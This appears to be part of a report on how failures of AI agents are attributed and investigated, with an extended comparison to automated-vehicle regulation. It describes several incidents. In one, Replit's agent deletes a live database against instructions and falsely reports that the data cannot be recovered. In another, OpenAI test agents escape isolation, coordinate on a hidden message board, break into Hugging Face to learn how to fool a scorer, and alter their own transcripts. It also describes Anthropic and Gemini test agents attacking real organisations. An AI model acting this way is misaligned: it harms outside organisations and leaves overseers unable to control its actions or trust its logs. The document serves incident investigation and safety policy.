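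Suppose instead that the date was right, but the planning agent failed to confirm the number with the school office, as it was required to. The wrong number did harm only because nobody checked it. The two benchmarks would give different answers for this run. Under the Who&When definition, the records agent is responsible because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the planning agent because the failure was still avoidable until that agent skipped the check.

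The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide blame between steps that interact, assigns each error half the blame in both cases. That is a reasonable division, but it doesn't show whether both errors need fixing. The school has to fix both the number and the date, whereas in the other case either a correct number or a working check would have been enough.

A failure may also have several possible corrections. The records agent could have asked the office for the number at step 1 instead of opening the list, and that would have saved the trip too. Opening the list was not a mistake, so somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake before anyone can use the definition to find the faulty step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with planted errors, some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

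Sometimes the scaffolding that combines the agents' reports needs repair, rather than any of the agents. In one case in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), five agents file reports, two of which are copies of the same wire story, and a faulty rule in the scaffolding counts the copies as independent sources. The study tests whether the rule is at fault by keeping the reports fixed and replaying only the later steps, with the rule working, broken and then restored.

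Experts often disagree about which steps were faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three experts and 56.1 per cent by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different views of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web first or start by writing code. In the long runs collected by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 per cent of the time.

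This disagreement leads In and colleagues to conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They ran a model several times and compared its ranking of suspect steps with the experts' combined ranking. The model did far better than chance, and mixing models from different companies improved the result. They are probably right that a ranked list is more useful than one answer, but the restart experiments suggest that a model can agree with experts about a step that did no damage.

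### Debugging aid or evidence

Current accuracy is good enough to help an engineer. On the long runs, the best method's guess was within five steps of the labelled error 37 per cent of the time. An engineer who reads eleven steps instead of 156 will often save an hour, and a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. Acting on the guess automatically is riskier. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting coding agents at the right moment, which they identified by testing restarts, would raise the success rate from 44 to 57 per cent, but restarting at the step a model flagged as the first mistake would lower it slightly.

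Current methods are not accurate enough for assigning responsibility. On long runs, the best method identifies the right agent about half the time, compared with 40 per cent for always choosing the agent most often at fault in that type of task. Even the 77 per cent accuracy achieved on short runs means identifying the wrong agent in nearly one failure in four. If the agents belong to different companies, such an error could put the blame on the wrong company, and who should pay is a separate legal question.

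An interested party with access to several models could also often choose one whose answer put the fault on somebody else. In the coding study, three models of different generations identified the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. An investigator should therefore treat the step a model identifies as a suspected error and test it by replay, both alone and together with any other suspected errors.

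## Four agent incidents and how they were investigated

Only the first of the four incidents involved a commercially deployed agent. The other three began in hacking tests, when agents under evaluation reached real systems on the internet. These three incidents are still relevant because they harmed or exposed outside organisations, and because the investigations show how much anyone can establish about an agent's failure afterwards.

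| Agent | Who was harmed or exposed | Who noticed | Time from first harm to identification | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | One customer | The customer | Almost none | Replit |
| OpenAI's test agents | Hugging Face and users of two other services | Hugging Face | About 9 days | Both companies, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's test agents | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | Anthropic | Up to 3 months for three incidents, about 7 for the fourth | Anthropic; METR has agreed to |
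| Google's Gemini | Three organisations | Not public | About 2 months | No published investigation |

### Replit's agent and a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

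Lemkin discovered himself that the data had been deleted, and he knew which agent was responsible because he had been giving it instructions. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had panicked. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he tried a rollback and it worked. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, there is little reason to trust its claim that it panicked. When an agent is asked to explain an action, it generates new text, which may have nothing to do with what caused the action.

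The damage was limited to one customer's project. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised a postmortem and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, that limit doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. The public record is mainly Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. No outside investigator seems to have examined the full trace, so it is still unclear why the agent ignored the instruction.

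### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to be isolated, but they all used the same internal store of software packages, and they got out by exploiting flaws in it. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the problem to training runs in May, when agents were accidentally given tasks they could not complete.

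| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Probed the package store for a way out, then began leaving each other notes in it | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
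| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the takeover, shut that copy of the store down, added restrictions and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on the 19th, the link to Hugging Face on the 20th, public disclosure on the 21st |

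The monitoring did work on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the staff who responded found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store as a message board. But OpenAI says when the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. They treated the takeover as a security flaw to repair, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

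Agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud firm Modal.

OpenAI identified its own agents partly by luck. While investigating the alert of 19 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that its attacker had stolen. Hugging Face's logs also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because the two companies had collected their records before either knew of the connection.

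### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI first planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but invited the researchers back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

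OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The inquiry therefore could not cover why staff had not acted on the warnings in May, or what the agents did inside OpenAI on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

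OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, but the researchers could say whether it had removed anything important. The removals they noted include some background on how the main model was trained and used, some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. Critics dispute whether an inquiry on these terms is independent, as a later section discusses.

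The researchers worked from two sets of data:

- **The message board.** OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.
- **The transcripts.** There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' raw reasoning included.

The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so almost any agent in that sample would have looked like an attacker. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from every agent that a simple search linked to the message board. To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, though many transcripts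 had small gaps. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the inquiry's percentages cover only those that found the board, so they don't show how an average agent behaved.

Three people could not read this much in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that the researchers sometimes did not catch for a while, and that the agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and that the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

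A second model could have checked part of this work. Hugging Face had run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse the same attack. Running such a model at OpenAI on a sample of the transcripts would have shown how far the conclusions depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the data leaving the company.

### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards switched off. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined it.

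The test helped to cause this. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into by the intended route, and the instructions allowed no other. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the package store and then to the board. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it.

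So the agents had little need to steal answers from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that they broke into the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. After reading the paper that describes the test, the agents expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how to fool it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

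The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They said they joined anyway mainly because the research into cheating would be useful to everyone on the board and because they were inclined to help other agents. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores so that the group could learn something. An investigator would have found any one of these transcripts hard to explain without reading the others.

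The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, the log in places showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out a more careful forgery. Where the agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they said they wanted to deceive the scorer and did not mention human investigators. But the investigators had to rely on the same logs, so the alterations could mislead them too.

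The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, so it may be the more reliable part of these transcripts. But nobody could test it by replay, because OpenAI had locked down the main model's weights on 23 July and even its own researchers could no longer use the model. The lockdown was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant that the findings about motive had to be based only on reading the transcripts.

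### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers each had a different part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a record of the attacker's actions on its own servers, containing more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly concluded that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents used and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had no reason to suspect that the attack came from another company's safety test.

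The investigators first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They used GLM-5.2 instead, which helped them finish in hours work that would normally take days.

The accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events but differ about motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a by-product of agents trying to solve their tasks, and says they inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant solutions. Wijk and colleagues put much more weight on the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His description fits either motive, since a server log records what an attacker did but not why. The outside researchers' explanation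 is probably the best of the three because they had the reasoning text, although AI agents read most of it for them.

Each account is also incomplete. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's technical report includes code and log evidence, while OpenAI's has almost none. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for the warnings in May and June, although a company is unlikely to invent evidence that it missed warnings.

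The biggest open question is where the behaviour came from. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model whose training overlapped with the weeks when the first board existed. According to Forlini, OpenAI also reported that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. The model may therefore have learned in training that looking for other agents is useful, but the outside researchers could not test this hypothesis under the agreed scope.

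### Anthropic's review and the incident it missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and by the next had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside testing firm called Irregular, had been connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the incidents involved six runs, the earliest in April.

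The models harmed outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, including a security company's scanner. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

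None of the three affected organisations had reported a problem before Anthropic notified them on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything, and without the review these incidents might never have been discovered.

The review still missed one incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for tests with possible internet access, in order to decide which transcripts to examine, and the search overlooked a set of these tests. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained an incident from about seven months earlier, in January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. A more careful reading of the 141,006 runs would not have found this incident, because the search had left it out of them.

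Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's judgement, nothing else as severe. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the scan works, but only weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

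Using a model as the reviewer calls for caution because it can be misled by the claims it reviews. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The analysis agents in the OpenAI inquiry had the same weakness. A reviewer that checks actions and network records first would be less likely to accept such claims.

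Anthropic's account of the harm and its causes also changed between July and September. The first report described access to the company's database, and the second added that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. After the replays described earlier in this report, Anthropic withdrew its first diagnosis that these were mainly operational failures. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that incident.

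METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents on better terms than it had at OpenAI. It will have an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. It will also have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published this investigation by early December 2026. Two other METR documents on Anthropic are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

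### Gemini and three organisations

Google's case resembles Anthropic's, but far less about it is public. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructed it from press reports of September 2026. In May, Gemini took part in a hacking test run by Irregular, in an environment that was supposed to be closed but had internet access. It entered the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice by using publicly exposed login details.

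Google confirmed this to reporters. It said that Gemini had taken the sites to be part of the test and had stopped in all three cases, and that the organisations had been notified. Google reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged the organisations had suffered no damage. Neither Google nor Irregular has named the organisations or the version of Gemini. The public has no logs, no account of what data Gemini saw and no outside assessment of the harm.

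The claim that Gemini stopped is therefore hard to evaluate. It stopped only after it had gained access, and nobody outside Google can tell why. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it usually continued in replays from the same point. Google has not published a comparable test.

Irregular's part in both cases raises the possibility of a common-cause failure. In both, a test environment had an internet connection it shouldn't have had, and a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular dates the notification about Gemini to late July, around the time Anthropic told Irregular about Anthropic's own incidents, so one discovery may have led to the other. Raftari warns, however, that the public evidence doesn't establish a shared technical cause. A detailed report from Irregular could settle this, and its other clients would learn whether their own tests need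 checking.

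## How automated vehicles are bounded, recorded and investigated

When a robotaxi injures someone in the United States, its operator has five days to tell a federal regulator. Officials can then demand records, seek a recall or take the company's cars off the road. Automated driving is the only field where law already provides for every part of the process this report describes, though no country yet has all the parts working together. Those parts are operating limits, recorders, incident reports, investigators and a named responsible company.

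The rules depend on how much of the driving the system does, which engineers grade from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the human must pay attention throughout and is still legally the driver. Even so, one verdict, described in a later section, made Tesla share the blame for a crash. A Level 3 system drives itself in some conditions and can alert the human to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4, meaning they can drive within set conditions without a human ready to take over. US regulators call Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems".

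### Where a vehicle may drive and how it stops

An automated vehicle is designed to drive itself only under set conditions, known as its operational design domain. These can include the area, road types, speed range, weather and time of day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a map of its domain in Northern California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve. The DMV approved a larger area in November 2025.

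A regulator can also shrink the domain in which automated vehicles may operate. In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on Bay Area freeways, and a recall and new restrictions followed. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until it shows that it has fixed the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every city, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later that month, it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), one over closed freeway lanes and one over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

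The freeway ban, like a spending cap, doesn't depend on the ability that failed, because the car can follow it using a map. A ban on active construction zones is less reliable because the car has to recognise a construction zone to avoid it, and it had already failed to do that.

California's newer rules let emergency services tell a company to clear its cars from an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

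A car that can't continue its trip, because a sensor has failed or fog has rolled in, must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. This is the road version of a fail-safe state. A Level 4 car has to reach it by itself. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but after a collision it can be much worse, as the Cruise case below shows.

### Who or what was driving

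Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar readings from the last few seconds before a crash. It was designed for human drivers, so it may not show whether a human was driving.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, therefore requires a second log. It records the event and time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre, has a severe failure or detects a collision. The log has room for 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months of use. Investigators can use it to tell whether the driver or the system was driving, but it gives them very little evidence of the cause, since it needn't include camera footage or how the software interpreted it. Robotaxi companies record far more for their own engineering.

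Regulation 157 applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States. According to APTA's *Notice and request for comments on a proposed Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a UN working party has since proposed a global regulation for automated driving systems in general, and the US government was taking comments on it in early 2026.

### The American crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed these rules from June 2025 and remains in force until April 2028. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, and covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

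| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage only, if above $1,000, or if the car was alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when a company receives notice, which includes an unverified complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. A company therefore can't postpone its report by declining to investigate. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

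In May 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that they will report about 5,425 crashes a year at Levels 3 to 5 and 3,704 at Level 2. The agency says the Level 2 figure matches the reports it has been receiving.

Ranking companies by these numbers would be a mistake. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company that reported 400 crashes in 100 million miles would have ten times as many crashes as one that reported 40 in 5 million, but half the crash rate. Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. A robotaxi transmits crash data almost at once, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of a crash. A report also doesn't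 imply fault. In one from March 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was waiting in traffic in Austin when the bus in front reversed into it.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised the 2025 amendment for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying result was a towed vehicle. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' work, but it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

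### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the timeline of the crash to the tenth of a second. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) summarises the NTSB's findings.

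| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected Herzberg, then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch, it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as a stationary "other" object in the car's lane and adjusted course slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and identified an emergency, but a built-in delay held back any response for one second in case of a false alarm |
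| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator once a crash was imminent |
| Impact | The car was travelling at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

At 39 mph, a car travels about 57 feet during that one-second delay. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car.

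The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it had no system for checking that the remaining one was alert. It also had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager for its road tests. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

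The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board also criticised the lack of federal safety standards. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, but the board can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

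An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The investigation had found causes in the software, the operator, the company and government, but only the operator, who had the least control over the design, was prosecuted. Making a human reviewer the last safeguard on a software agent may lead to the same result.

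### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car and tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet.

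Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. At the meetings, staff played a video and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

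The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case also shows why regulators need direct access to the raw record. The car had recorded the dragging, but officials had to rely on Cruise to tell them about it.

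### Waymo and the school buses

The most important current investigation is into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, though nobody was hurt. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading children. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, one of them while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had updated all its cars by mid-November. It filed a recall in December.

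The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that six vehicles passed the bus, so five human drivers broke the same law. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and it later added a March incident to its investigation.

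This incident should worry anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because the car requested help and the remote assistant's answer made things worse. If remote assistants commonly give wrong answers, a better bus detector will fix only part of the problem. A safer design would keep the car waiting when its cameras suggest a bus, even if the assistant answers "No".

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Software agents need this step too. After a vendor announces a fix, somebody should count the failures to see whether it worked.

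The crash-reporting order did not help expose the violations because no car hit anything. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Waymo's chief safety officer maintained that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but testing it would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter a stopped school bus.

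### Britain's named company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must become a self-driving vehicle's "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives before the vehicle can be authorised for the road. If the vehicle doesn't need anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. In a case like Tempe, the prosecutor would have had to look at the company first under these rules, but only if the car had been authorised and was no longer a prototype with a safety driver.

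The Act also addresses what went wrong at Cruise by making it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give it false information. Senior managers can be personally liable for this crime. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, without establishing blame or liability.

Most of this has not yet been put into practice, so nobody can yet say how well the inspectors will work. The Act became law in May 2024, but its main parts depend on detailed regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In 2025 ministers brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

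### What carries over to software agents

Operating limits carry over best to AI agents, as long as something other than the model can check them. Account permissions can enforce a rule that an agent may use only two specified accounts on weekdays, much as a map can enforce a ban on freeways. A rule that the agent may handle only routine requests depends on the agent recognising unusual ones, just as a ban on construction zones depends on the vehicle recognising them. The minimal risk condition also carries over, but Cruise's mistake suggests defining several, since an agent that stops halfway through a transaction can also do harm.

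The reporting order is a good example to follow when drafting rules for AI agents because its triggers are facts that a junior employee can check, such as whether an air bag deployed. California's AI law, by contrast, requires a judgment about whether a model deceived its developer. An order for agents could list events such as the deletion of a production database or access to a system outside the permitted set. It should also require companies to report how many tasks their agents perform. Software can easily count tasks, and without that figure the public would again be unable to compare companies.

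The biggest difference is that agent failures are harder to see. A car crash leaves damage, and often an injured person or a witness, at a known place and time, while bad advice from an agent often leaves no such evidence. The school-bus cases are the most similar vehicle failures, and they were discovered because outsiders had cameras. For agents, the outsiders with records are banks, cloud hosts and the owners of websites that agents visit, so a reporting scheme should accept reports from them as well as from developers.

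Cars also have number plates, and their operators need permits. Waymo holds one permit from the DMV and another, which lets it charge fares, under rules that the state's utilities commission applies (CPUC, 2026). Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service itself, so there is seldom doubt about which company to contact. A software agent, by contrast, may combine products from four companies, and anyone with a suitable computer can run one without telling the authorities. Registering every agent is therefore unrealistic. Britain's approach could still work in fields that already require a licence, such as banking or medicine. The regulator could refuse to let an agent act until one company had agreed in writing to take responsibility for what it does.

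## Who investigates, and with what powers

After a serious robotaxi crash, the NTSB can demand evidence without the company's consent. No American body has that role for software agents. When an agent does harm, the investigator may be the company, an outside group it invites, a regulator or, if Congress creates one, a standing safety board.

| | The company | An invited group | A regulator | A safety board |
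|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | None | Partial, since the company sets the terms | High | High, and it has no enforcement record to defend |
| Access | Everything | What the company agrees to show | What the law lets it demand | The same, plus franker interviews |
| Power to compel evidence | Only over its own staff | None | Yes | Yes, if the law grants subpoenas |
| Publication | As it chooses | Subject to the company's redactions | Often little until a case ends | Normally a full public report |
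| Expertise | Best on its own systems | Strong, but few people | Thin so far | Hired, or borrowed from industry |

Only the company can start investigating on the first day, but it can be slow to tell anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Australia's prime minister said OpenAI notified the government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox.

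A company can also destroy evidence without meaning to. When OpenAI replaced its compromised package store on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there, Wijk and colleagues report. OpenAI was repairing a security flaw and didn't know that anyone would need the messages. A legal duty to preserve evidence would help investigators. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would require developers to keep model weights and system records for them.

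### Why safety boards avoid blame

The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine or prosecute anyone. Federal law also bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Manufacturers and operators can join an investigation as "parties" and lend their engineers, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

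This separation makes it less risky for staff to be frank. When an alert went off at OpenAI in June, for example, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. If their account could decide a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would want it to be short. But a safety investigator needs to know what the alert displayed, what else the staff were dealing with, and why the takeover looked like an ordinary security flaw. Those details could help improve the alert, while a finding of employee error might only get someone dismissed.

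The protection covers the board's report and conclusions but not the underlying facts, so a victim's lawyer can still obtain the same logs and question the same engineer under oath. It also doesn't prevent criminal charges, which prosecutors brought against the operator in the Tempe crash. An engineer who might face charges therefore still has a reason to say little to investigators.

### METR's proposal

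A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a standard procedure for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, in-depth investigations of the most serious incidents. In May 2026, METR had already published details of 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover tracks.

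Investigators would first establish what the agents did. They would identify the models involved, the conditions and the active safeguards, and trace how the agents' reasoning changed. They would also find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

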